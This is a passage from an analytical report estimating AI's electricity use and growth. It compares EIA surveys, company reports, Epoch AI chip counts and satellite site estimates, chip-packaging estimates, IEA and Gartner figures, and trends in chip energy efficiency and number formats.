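The agency's new approach is more gradual. In March 2026, the EIA started three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data centre. Senator Warren's office (2026) objected that this would cover only a fraction of the country's sites. In a letter to the senator, the EIA's administrator called the pilots a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey and said the agency planned a second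 round in at least three more states.

On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed the national survey itself. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes an annual questionnaire for every US data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. The EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year. The first round, in 2027, would ask about 2026, so it could not confirm the growth that the IEA reports for 2025. The published notice does not state whether answering will be compulsory.

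The EIA has not yet published the questions for its national survey, so it is unclear whether the survey will distinguish AI. The pilots ask about each data centre's type and servers. If the national survey keeps those questions and also asks for the number of accelerators, statisticians could separate AI-focused sites from the rest. The pilots also ask about electricity that sites generate themselves, which matters for AI because a site with its own gas turbines can use far more electricity than the grid's meters record.

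### Company reports

Spencer and Singh also collected electricity figures for Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Together the four companies used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the world total for data centres and 20% more than the year before. This figure is partly an estimate, because Spencer and Singh derived Amazon's electricity use from its water use, presumably using the company's figure for water per kilowatt-hour.

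The companies' combined total includes web search, video, storage and rented cloud servers as well as AI. It leaves out AI developers that run their own sites, such as xAI, and specialist AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave. The total's 20% growth therefore does not measure the growth of AI, although AI probably caused much of the increase.

The reports allow a rough check on the IEA's model. The four companies' consumption grew by 20% to 110 TWh in 2024, an increase of about 18 TWh. In the model, the consumption of all hyperscale data centres also rose by 18 TWh, from 148 to 166 TWh. Both figures are unlikely to be right and cover the same kind of site, because then no other hyperscale operator would have grown at all. Most likely, the four companies also count electricity they use in rented space. The model counts that space as colocation, where consumption rose by 32 TWh. If the companies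 do not count it, the model underestimates growth at hyperscale sites.

Company reports also appear late. When the IEA published its estimate for 2025 in April 2026, none of the four had released figures for that year.

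## Estimating the power capacity of AI chips and sites

Other researchers estimate how much power AI equipment could draw, rather than how much electricity it used. They count the chips manufacturers have sold or packaged, or they measure data centres from satellite images and permits. Both methods give a capacity in gigawatts and require no assumption about how busy the machines are.

### Counting the chips sold

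In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. For each type of chip and each quarter since the start of 2022, it calculated:

Power capacity = chips sold × rated power per chip × 2.5

The multiplier of 2.5 is Epoch AI's overhead factor of 2.44, rounded up, which covers servers, networks, cooling and conversion losses. A million 1,000 W chips count as 2.5 GW, and the total of 30 GW implies about 12 GW for the chips alone. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a much lower figure from the same database, "over 10 gigawatts", which probably excludes the overhead.

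The sales figures cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras and Groq, which it thinks would change the total little. Its data for the last quarter of 2025 were incomplete, so it filled the gap by extending the earlier growth of Nvidia, Google and AMD. If the total doubled during 2025, the last quarter added about 5 GW, so a 20% error in that quarter's sales would change the total by only 1 GW.

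The multiplier affects the total more. Epoch AI's multiplier includes a peak PUE of 1.4, but its database of individual sites normally assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers, which own many of the chips. Using 1.2 everywhere would reduce the multiplier to 2.1 and the total to 25 GW. Epoch AI's *Estimation* implies a similar multiplier, using a factor of 1.82 for other hardware and an average PUE of 1.14 for specialised AI sites in 2023. The average peak PUE of sites in the database is 1.3, which would give 27 GW. The published 30 GW is therefore probably a little high, even if the chip count is right.

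The total also includes every chip sold since 2022, whether it was running, broken or still in a warehouse at the end of 2025.

### Counting chip packages

Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, starts from an earlier stage of production, chip packaging. An AI chip needs very fast memory beside its processor, so manufacturers join the two in a single package. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of this work, using a technique called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). TSMC could not meet demand in 2023 or 2024, so its packaging capacity limited how many AI chips anyone could make. Little of that capacity goes to other products. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity, by value, in 2025.

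De Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, used analysts' estimates that TSMC could process 126,500 silicon wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. Analysts also estimate how much of this capacity went to Nvidia and AMD. The size of each package determines how many fit on a wafer, which gives the number of chips. The last column below shows the number of chips multiplied by the rated power of each.

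| Chips | Wafers | Chips per wafer | Number of chips | Rated power (W) | Total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere, 2023 | 27,642 | 28 | 774,000 | 400 | 0.31 |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2023 | 27,642 | 29 | 802,000 | 700 | 0.56 |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2024 | 115,059 | 29 | 3,337,000 | 700 | 2.34 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 301,000 | 700 | 0.21 |
| AMD MI200, 2023 | 10,442 | 16 | 167,000 | 500 | 0.08 |
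| AMD MI300, 2024 | 32,774 | 12 | 393,000 | 750 | 0.29 |
| Total | | | 5,774,000 | | 3.8 |

Nvidia and AMD used only 57% of TSMC's packaging capacity over the two years. Most of the rest went to custom chips such as Google's TPUs, whose package size and power the companies do not disclose. If those chips need as much power per wafer, the total rises to 6.7 GW. Complete servers have a rated power at least 79% higher than their AI chips, which brings it to 12.0 GW. De Vries-Gao then assumes a utilisation of 65% and a PUE of 1.2:

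12.0 GW × 0.65 × 1.2 = 9.4 GW

Counting only Nvidia and AMD chips gives 5.3 GW, or about 46 TWh over a full year. That is the low end of the estimate, which runs up to 82 TWh. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside the companies knows how much power the custom chips use.

The 9.4 GW is an estimate of average draw, unlike Epoch AI's 30 GW, and it may be too high. De Vries-Gao multiplies rated power by utilisation, which assumes that a server at 65% utilisation draws 65% of its rated power. Under LBNL's formula, an H100 server at that utilisation draws about 53%, because even a busy server draws less than its rated power. Using this percentage would reduce the 9.4 GW to 7.6 GW.

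TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity again in 2025. On that basis, De Vries-Gao projected in June 2025 that AI systems could draw 23 GW by the end of the year if the new packaging lines worked well and customers installed the chips promptly. Dividing this by the 65% utilisation rate gives a power capacity of 35 GW, compared with Epoch AI's 30 GW. Some difference is expected because packaging capacity sets an upper limit on production. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-component estimates also notes that companies usually sell finished chips weeks or months after packaging them, so some chips packaged in 2025 were not sold until 2026.

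A second paper, *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), used power draws of 9.4 GW and 23 GW to calculate lower and upper limits for AI's carbon emissions in 2025. The upper limit assumes that the draw expected at the end of December lasted all year, which would use 201 TWh. A steady rise from 9.4 to 23 GW would average about 16 GW and use 142 TWh, close to the 150 TWh that the IEA's figures imply.

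### Measuring sites from satellite images and permits

Chip counts do not show where the chips are or whether they are running. Epoch AI also keeps a database of individual sites, which it finds through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. From above, a large AI data centre looks much like a warehouse with rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the site database explains how it turns the cooling units into an estimate of power. A site needs enough cooling to remove the heat from its IT equipment. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how a unit's cooling capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates:

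IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total site power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Satellite images of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW calculated from the towers' water flow, which is listed in a permit.

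Permits can also give a separate estimate of a site's power. Diesel generators pollute the air, so operators normally need a permit that lists how many they will install and how large they are. The total capacity of the backup generators often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it increasingly covers only part of it. If Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it calculates the power from that number instead, which is more reliable. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it compared six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

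Misidentifying equipment can cause large errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Overall, Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The work would be hard to repeat exactly because, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out, the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

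Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%. At the end of November, it had 99 sites, with 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total site power. Much of this increase came from adding sites that already existed, so the database's total does not directly measure growth.

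The five largest sites at the end of November 2026 account for 28% of the IT power in the database:

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 |

The ranking of sites by power capacity is uncertain. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The estimates could be off by a factor of up to 1.4, so New Carlisle's capacity could be from about 740 to 1,450 MW.

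The IEA used satellite images for a smaller group of 21 large AI sites in the United States, each designed for between 600 MW and 5 GW. Spencer and Singh report that the sites' combined capacity tripled to more than 6 GW within 18 months. They estimated capacity from the floor space of finished buildings, which is a weaker guide than cooling equipment because the same floor space can hold racks with very different power needs, and operators often take months to fill a new building with servers. The growth rate is also unrepresentative, because the IEA chose sites that companies were still building.

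### A total for 2026

Epoch AI's overview of AI energy use from July 2026 gives no new exact total. Ostrovsky writes only that AI computing uses "tens of gigawatts", comparable to New York State's peak. The site database allows a rough update. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of the world's installed AI compute on 3 December 2026. If it covered the same share of power capacity, the world total would be:

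20.4 GW / 0.46 = 44 GW

The 90% confidence interval for coverage is 30% to 79%, so the total could be anywhere from 26 to 68 GW. It is more likely to be above 44 GW than below, because the sites in the database probably have a smaller share of the world's AI power capacity than of its compute. Most of them opened in 2024 or later and have newer chips, which do more computing per watt.

Epoch AI uses the count of chips sold to estimate what share of the world's AI compute its sites contain, so that estimate is not an independent check on the count.

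### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

Estimates of electricity use based on capacity can be much higher than those from the IEA's model. S&P Global, which works from installed capacity, estimates that all data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, compared with the IEA's 485 TWh. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) attributes up to two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which only S&P Global includes. Most of the rest probably comes from different assumptions about how heavily operators use their capacity, though neither S&P Global nor the IEA publishes its full method.

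If AI drew 30 GW all year, it would use 263 TWh. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 150 TWh in 2025, an average draw of 17 GW, so the gap is about 113 TWh. Our World in Data puts the IEA's figure at 155 TWh, which makes little difference here.

Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI's 30 GW is the total at the end of December, while the IEA's figure covers the whole year. If capacity doubled during 2025, it averaged about 22 GW. If it grew by only 50%, as the IEA estimates consumption did, it averaged about 25 GW. Doubling seems more likely, because TSMC was doubling its packaging capacity and Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power requirements have roughly doubled every year.

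New chips also take time to reach a data centre and start running. Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter when it estimates which chips a site has. During rapid growth, this delay reduces working capacity by 10–16%. Finally, large AI sites typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average. The table applies these corrections one after another.

| Correction | If capacity grew 50% in 2025 (TWh) | If capacity doubled in 2025 (TWh) |
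|---|---|---|
| All 30 GW at full power all year | 263 | 263 |
| Average capacity during the year | 216 | 190 |
| Chips start work one quarter after sale | 195 | 159 |
| Sites draw 80% of capacity | 156 | 128 |
| Sites draw 60% of capacity (instead of 80%) | 117 | 96 |

Growth during the year accounts for 47–73 TWh of the gap, the delay for 21–30 TWh, and running at part load for 32–78 TWh. Together they can explain the whole gap, and in most cases they add up to more than it. If capacity doubled, the chips in Epoch AI's count used 96–128 TWh, well below the IEA's figure.

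The mismatch is clearer for servers alone, without cooling and networks. Gartner estimates that AI-optimised servers used 95 TWh in 2025, and the IEA's 62 TWh for accelerated servers in 2024 gives the same figure when increased by 53%. That is an average draw of 10.8 GW. In Epoch AI's count, the servers had a combined rating of about 18 GW at the end of 2025, but only 11–14 GW on average over the year after allowing for growth and the delay. To use 95 TWh, they would have had to run at about 80–97% of their rated power all year. LBNL assumes far less for an H100 server, at 70% when working and about 40% on average.

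The IEA and Gartner probably include more equipment than Epoch AI does. Epoch AI leaves out chips sold before 2022, some of which were still running. The market research data may also include servers for scientific computing and servers with small or older accelerators that do little of today's AI work. The IEA's model may also overcount servers, since it relies mainly on IDC data from before IDC lowered its shipment figures.

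Alternatively, Epoch AI may have missed some chips. De Vries-Gao's projection for the end of 2025 implies servers rated at 29 GW in total. Allowing for growth during the year, these servers would need to average only about 56% of their rating to use 95 TWh, or 70% with a delay of one quarter. Those averages are easier to believe, but the projection requires TSMC's customers to have received nearly every chip its packaging lines could produce.

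The estimated growth rate also depends on which of these explanations is right. If old and small accelerators use much of the electricity in the IEA's total, and their number is barely growing, then electricity use by the newest AI chips grew by more than 50% in 2025.

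## How fast AI use grows against all data centres and world demand

The IEA estimates that electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew about three times as fast in 2025 as use at all data centres, which grew over five times as fast as world use. The table shows these growth rates and the amounts of electricity involved.

| | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Added (TWh) | Growth | Share of world electricity, 2025 |
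|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres (derived) | 100 | 150 | 50 | 50% | 0.5% |
| Other data centres (derived) | 316 | 335 | 19 | 6% | 1.2% |
| All data centres | 416 | 485 | 69 | 17% | 1.7% |
| World | 27,800 | 28,600 | 800 | 3% | 100% |

Spencer and Singh give the totals for all data centres. The two derived rows are less certain, because the IEA has published a growth rate for AI-focused sites but no yearly totals. Two other IEA statements support the derived figures. Kauf's *Powering the Digital Economy* (2026), a set of slides for a June conference, shows consumption tripling at AI sites between 2025 and 2030 and rising by 40% at conventional ones. Conventional sites would use about 480 TWh in 2030, so a 40% rise implies 343 TWh in 2025, which leaves 142 TWh for AI. The 2024 figure fits an earlier projection, summarised in ERRA's *IEA Report*, that demand from AI sites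 would "more than quadruple" by 2030. If they use about 450 TWh in 2030 and the multiple is between four and five, they used 90–113 TWh in 2024.

Electricity use grew by about 50 TWh at AI-focused sites in 2025 and by about 6% at other data centres. With allowance for rounding, including in the 50% figure, the ranges are 45–57 TWh and 4–8%.

In 2025, AI-focused sites accounted for nearly three-quarters of the growth in data-centre electricity use, but only about 6% of the growth in world demand. All data centres together accounted for 9% of the growth in world demand. According to the IEA, transport accounted for over 10%, mostly because of electric vehicles. If data centres had used no more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, world demand would have grown by 2.6% instead of 2.9%.

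Weather also explains part of the gap between the 17% growth in data-centre consumption and the 3% growth in world demand in 2025. World demand grew by 4.4% in 2024, when heat waves increased the use of air conditioning, and an early monsoon in India held demand down in 2025. Data-centre consumption grew 3.5 times as fast as world demand in 2024 and 5.5 times as fast in 2025, although its own growth rate rose only from 16% to 17%.

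### Growth of the total as a weighted average

Let A be the electricity that AI-focused sites use in the first year and B the electricity that other data centres use. If the two groups grow at rates a and b, they add aA + bB in the second year. Dividing this by the first year's total gives the growth rate of the whole sector:

Total growth = a × A / (A + B) + b × B / (A + B)

The growth of the total is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by each group's share of consumption in the first year. AI-focused sites had 24% of the total in 2024, so for 2025:

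Total growth = 0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 6% = 12.0% + 4.6% = 16.6%

The weights have to come from the first year. AI's share had risen to 31% by 2025, and weighting by that share would give 19.6%, which is how fast the total would grow in 2026 if both groups repeated their 2025 growth rates.

While AI's share is small, the total grows much more slowly than AI. With the same two rates, the total would grow by 8% if AI had a 5% share, 28% if it had half and 41% if it had 80%. Its growth approaches 50% only as AI-focused sites come to use nearly all the electricity.

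Faster growth in total data-centre consumption is weak evidence that AI consumption is growing faster. The total grew by about 12% a year in the five years before the IEA's first AI report in April 2025, by 16% in 2024 and by 17% in 2025. A rising AI share could produce this pattern even if AI's own growth were slowing. Suppose other data centres grew by 6% in 2024, as they did in 2025. Consumption at AI-focused sites would then have grown by 62% in 2024, from about 62 to 100 TWh, and by 50% in 2025, while growth of the total rose.

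Gartner's figures show the effect more clearly because they include a forecast for each type of equipment. Gartner expects growth in total data-centre electricity use to rise from 15.5% in 2025 to 26.4% in 2026, while growth in the electricity use of AI-optimised servers stays at 84%. Part of the rise comes from faster growth in cooling and other infrastructure, and most of the rest from AI servers starting the year with a larger share of the total, 21% instead of 13%. For 2027, Gartner expects AI servers' growth to fall to 48% but total growth to fall only to 24.1%. Total growth is therefore a poor guide to AI growth in both years.

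The rule can also be used to calculate AI's growth from the total, but only with a good estimate of growth at other data centres. Each percentage point of growth at those other data centres is 3.2 TWh, and counting that electricity as AI growth instead would raise AI's growth rate by about 3.2 points. Given total growth of 16.6% in 2025, AI-focused sites grew by 69% if the other data centres did not grow at all, and by 41% if the others grew by 9%, the average rate that the IEA had projected for conventional servers.

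### Continuing the 2025 rates to 2030

Applying growth of 50% and 6% every year from 2025 gives the following.

| Year | AI-focused (TWh) | Other (TWh) | Total (TWh) | Growth of total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 150 | 335 | 485 | 17% | 31% |
| 2026 | 225 | 355 | 580 | 20% | 39% |
| 2027 | 338 | 376 | 714 | 23% | 47% |
| 2028 | 506 | 399 | 905 | 27% | 56% |
| 2029 | 759 | 423 | 1,182 | 31% | 64% |
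| 2030 | 1,139 | 448 | 1,587 | 34% | 72% |

AI-focused sites would use about 1,140 TWh in 2030 and other data centres about 450 TWh. Together, they would use two-thirds more than the IEA projects in its Base Case. The growth rate of their combined use would double over the period, even though neither group's own growth rate would rise.

This calculation is a poor forecast, because growth at a constant percentage requires larger additions every year. The electricity use of AI-focused sites rose by 50 TWh in 2025 and would have to rise by 380 TWh in 2030. The 2030 increase equals 43 GW of average draw, or 62 GW of power capacity if the sites run at 70% of capacity. Spencer and Singh put the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, so the 2030 additions would cost $2.5–3.1 trillion at today's prices. Their outlook requires $3.9 trillion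 for all data centres over the five years from 2026 to 2030.

Equipment would also have to arrive much faster than it does now. Transformers take two to three years to deliver, gas turbines take about five, and a new grid connection takes five to ten years in many places. A turbine ordered at the end of 2026 may not arrive before the end of the period in the table.

The result is also very sensitive to the starting growth rate, which is an estimate for a single year. With growth of 40% a year instead of 50%, AI-focused sites would use about 810 TWh in 2030, and with 60% they would use about 1,570 TWh.

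### Growth by region

If AI drove most of the growth in 2025, consumption should have grown fastest where companies installed the most AI chips relative to existing data centres. Spencer and Singh's regional figures broadly fit this.

| Region | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Added (TWh) | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 183 | 224 | 41 | 19% | 22% |
| China | 102 | 117 | 15 | 21% | 15% |
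| Europe | 68 | 72 | 4 | 3% | 6% |
| Rest of the world (derived) | 63 | 72 | 9 | 13% | 14% |
| World | 416 | 485 | 69 | 16% | 17% |

The United States accounted for 44% of the world's data-centre electricity consumption in 2024 and 59% of its growth in 2025. Between 2015 and 2024, consumption grew by an average of 12% a year in the United States and 15% in China, according to an IEA text that REGlobal reprinted. In 2025, it grew at nearly double that average rate in the United States and at about the average rate in China. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database are all American, as one would expect if AI caused the difference between the two countries.

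Applying the weighted-growth rule in reverse gives a rough estimate of AI's share of data-centre electricity use in each region. If AI-focused sites grew by 50% and other data centres by 6% in every region, the regional growth rates imply that AI would have accounted for 37% of data-centre consumption in the United States in 2024, 20% in China and none in Europe. The United States would have used 68 of the 100 TWh consumed by AI-focused sites worldwide.

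The European result cannot be right, since Europe has AI data centres. Electricity use at its other data centres probably grew by less than 6%. If AI-focused sites used a tenth of Europe's data-centre electricity in 2024 and their use grew by 50%, use at the other sites grew by only about 1%. The 68 and 72 TWh figures are also rounded to whole numbers, so the true overall growth rate could be anywhere from 4% to 7%.

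Gartner's figures suggest a much more even spread. It forecasts that in 2026 AI-optimised servers will use 36% of data-centre electricity in the United States, as TechRadar reports, and 31% worldwide. Tom's Hardware gives 68 TWh for these American servers, which is only 39% of Gartner's world total. In both sets of figures, AI has a larger share of data-centre electricity in the United States than worldwide, but the size of the gap differs widely.

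Direct evidence on the chips is limited because sales counts do not show where they went. For China, Spencer and Singh cite a register of 42 clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs each, or at least 420,000 chips. If those chips needed as much power as H100s and the sites ran at 70% of capacity, they would use about 4 TWh a year. That is a minimum, since some clusters may have far more than 10,000 GPUs, and it is too low to show whether AI caused most of China's 15 TWh increase.

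The IEA's regional split rests mainly on a market research firm's sales figures, so the high American growth rate partly reflects where that firm believes manufacturers sold their servers. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, gives a very different split. *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reports the Authority's estimates as 256 TWh for the United States in 2025, which is 14% above the IEA's figure, and 74.4 TWh for China, which is 36% below it.

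National statistics offer a limited check on the American figure. The IEA attributes about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025 to data centres. Storrow's report that 256 TWh is 6% of US consumption implies a national total of about 4,270 TWh. Demand grew by 2%, or about 84 TWh, and the 41 TWh increase from data centres is about half of that. If the estimate of an increase so large relative to the national total were badly wrong, it would be hard to reconcile with US statistics. In China, however, total demand rose by about 460 TWh, so the 15 TWh increase from data centres could be twice as large, or zero, without noticeably changing the national figures.

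### How firm the 50% is

The estimated growth rate of AI use is sensitive to errors in the 2024 and 2025 figures because the 2024 figure is small. An error of 10 TWh in that figure is 2% of all data-centre consumption but 10% of AI consumption. If the true figures were 110 TWh for 2024 and 140 TWh for 2025, AI use grew by 27%. If they were 90 and 160 TWh, it grew by 78%. These are extreme cases, because many errors affect both years alike and leave the growth rate unchanged. A wrong count of the servers shipped in 2025 would distort the growth rate more.

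Revisions have so far been small. In 2026 the IEA revised its estimate of world data-centre consumption in 2024 from the roughly 415 TWh in its 2025 report to 416 TWh, and its estimate for the United States from around 180 to 183 TWh. Gartner estimated in November 2025 that AI-optimised servers would use 93 TWh that year, and raised this to 95 TWh the following June. If the 2024 base is unchanged, even that revision raises the growth in their electricity use between 2024 and 2025 from 80% to 84%.

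Stable estimates can still be wrong. The IEA's model depends on the IT industry's figures and projections for server shipments, which can change later. IDC, for example, has lowered its count of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024. If the IEA adopted the lower count for 2024 and left 2025 unchanged, its growth rate for AI would rise.

Estimates of growth in electricity use in 2025 agree much more closely for all data centres than for AI. The IEA and the International Data Center Authority both put growth for all data centres at 17%, and Gartner puts it at 15.5%. For AI, Gartner estimates 84% and the IEA 50%.

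Gartner and the IEA agree to within two percentage points on the growth of data centres' total electricity use, but they also disagree about the growth of non-AI use. In Gartner's figures, AI-optimised servers accounted for 43 of the 60 TWh that data centres added. Including a proportional share of cooling and other infrastructure, as the IEA's figure for AI-focused sites probably does, would raise AI's increase to 65 TWh. That is more than the whole increase, so non-AI use would have fallen by about 2%. In the IEA's figures, it grew by 6%.

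The IEA's breakdown by type of data centre suggests some growth outside AI. In it, consumption rises by 20% at hyperscale sites, 18% at colocation and service provider sites, and 8% at enterprise sites, which probably have few AI servers. But these numbers come from the same model as the 50% figure, so they are not an independent check on it.

AI electricity use plausibly grew by 40–80% in 2025. The lower end is correct only if electricity use by other data centres grew by about 9%, and the upper end is roughly Gartner's figure with cooling included. Epoch AI's chip count suggests growth in the upper half of the range, since AI's power capacity seems to have about doubled during the year.

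### Evidence on 2026

For 2026 there are forecasts and partial evidence but no estimate of a full year's consumption. Gartner's forecast from June has data centres using 565 TWh and AI-optimised servers 175 TWh. (TechRadar reported the 26% increase as if it had already happened.)

Gartner's forecast for AI servers looks demanding. An extra 80 TWh over a year is an average draw of 9.1 GW. If servers average 40% of their rated power, as LBNL's assumptions imply for H100 servers, that would take about 23 GW of additional servers. Because each year's figure reflects the average number of servers in use, companies would have had to install most of them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's count implies that all the AI servers sold from 2022 to 2025 had a combined rating of only 18 GW. Spencer and Singh cite analysts who estimate that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that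 AI chips need, can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Gartner's forecast is easier to believe if servers run much closer to their limits, because 13 GW would be enough if they averaged 70% of rated power.

Spending points to rapid growth as well. According to Spencer and Singh, large cloud and AI infrastructure companies plan to increase capital expenditure by 75% in 2026, to $715 billion. The spending increase overstates the growth in equipment because memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Some of the money also pays for buildings and power equipment that will not be in use until 2027 or later.

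The site data leave the growth rate very uncertain. Scaling up Epoch AI's database gives about 44 GW of AI power capacity in early December 2026. The chip count gives roughly 27 GW at the end of 2025, if it uses the database's average peak PUE. Capacity would then have grown by 63%, but the range for the later figure is 26–68 GW, which allows anything from no growth to 150%.

US grid data may be the first to narrow this down. The IEA expects US demand to grow by close to 2% in 2026, led by data centres, air conditioning and industry. If US data centres grew by 26%, the rate Gartner forecasts worldwide, they would add 59 TWh to the IEA's 2025 figure. That would be about two-thirds of the national growth, up from half in 2025. Another year at 22% would add 49 TWh. The 10 TWh difference is about 0.2% of US electricity use, so a hot summer could easily hide it.

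## Computing done per kilowatt-hour

Converting electricity into compute requires a figure for hardware efficiency, the number of arithmetic operations performed per unit of electricity. Dividing a chip's peak operations per second by its rated power in watts gives its operations per joule. For 8-bit operations on Nvidia's H100, which has a rated power of 700 W, the result is:

Hardware efficiency = 1.979 × 10¹⁵ / 700 = 2.83 × 10¹² operations per joule

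A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so an H100 at its peak does about 10¹⁹ operations (ten quintillion) for each kilowatt-hour.

### Chips, servers and sites

The same chip has a much lower efficiency if the calculation includes the equipment around it. Nvidia's H100 server has eight chips and a rated power of 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. Epoch AI's factors of 1.14 for network and other IT equipment and 1.4 for cooling and losses bring this to 2,035 W. (Those factors describe a newer Nvidia system, so the last row is approximate.)

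| H100 efficiency measured for | Power per chip (W) | Operations per joule (trillion) | Operations per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip | 700 | 2.83 | 10.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| The server | 1,275 | 1.55 | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| The whole site | 2,035 | 0.97 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Anyone who multiplies a site's electricity use by the efficiency on a chip's data sheet will therefore overestimate its computing almost threefold.

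The energy efficiency of chips and servers can also improve at different rates. An H100 server has a rated power of 1.82 W per watt of its GPUs, compared with 1.53 W for Nvidia's GB200 rack, from the later Blackwell generation. Replacing the H100 server with the GB200 rack therefore improves efficiency by a factor 19% larger for the whole system than for the chips alone. Part of this difference may come from Nvidia's choice of ratings, since an H100 server rarely if ever draws its full 10.2 kW.

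All these figures are for peak performance. In LBNL's model, an H100 server at 20% utilisation does half as much work per kilowatt-hour as one at 80%.

### The trend for leading chips

Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs, measured with 16-bit numbers, had doubled every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, an overview with entries up to September 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year. Spencer and Singh estimate 30–40% a year over the past decade, but they used Epoch AI's hardware data, so their figure is not independent confirmation.

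Over five years, efficiency rises 3.7-fold if it improves by 30% a year and 5.4-fold if it improves by 40%. Spencer and Singh add that the gains have been uneven and are gradually slowing, because manufacturers are finding it harder to shrink transistors.

Nvidia rates the Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack at 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and 1,200 W (the standard version uses 1,000 W). It does 47% more operations per joule than the H100, which went on sale a little over two years earlier, so efficiency rose about 19% a year. Including its smaller server overhead, the gain is 75%, or about 28% a year.

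The trend also describes leading chips, which are not necessarily the ones companies buy most. The most efficient chip in Rahman's comparison was Meta's MTIA, which could perform up to 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. Meta designed the MTIA for its own use, while the H100 was the most widely used AI chip at the time.

### Number formats

A chip can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits (ones and zeros). Using fewer bits takes less memory and simpler circuits, so halving the number of bits typically doubles the peak number of operations per second. According to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, AI developers have been moving to formats with fewer bits as manufacturers build chips that support these formats.

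Switching an H100 from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the operations it performs with the same electricity. An analyst who compares 16-bit ratings for old chips with 8-bit ratings for new ones would count that doubling as an improvement in hardware.

The choice of number format affects long-run trends too. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the efficiency of GPUs used for machine learning, measured in 32-bit operations, rose 26% a year, doubling every 3.0 years. Rahman's figure for 16-bit operations is about 40% a year. Newer AI chips have tensor cores, circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic of AI models, which work with the shorter formats. In Epoch AI's breakdown of GPU speed, the raw number of operations per second rose by around 20% a year, and tensor cores and shorter formats provided further gains.

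Chips usually compare similarly on 16-bit and 8-bit ratings, because both rise together. The 4-bit ratings of the latest Nvidia chips are an exception. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications, excluding "sparse" calculations.

| Chip | Rated power (W) | 16-bit operations per joule (trillion) | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| B200 in a GB200 rack | 1,200 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
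| B300 in a GB300 rack | 1,400 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Nvidia's B300 is 50% faster than the B200 at 4-bit calculations and no faster at 8-bit ones, and it uses a sixth more power. Computing per kilowatt-hour therefore rose by 29% at 4 bits and fell by 14% at 8 bits. From the H100 to the B300, about three years, the gain is 26% (8% a year) if both chips use 8-bit numbers, and 3.8-fold (56% a year) if each uses the shortest format it supports.

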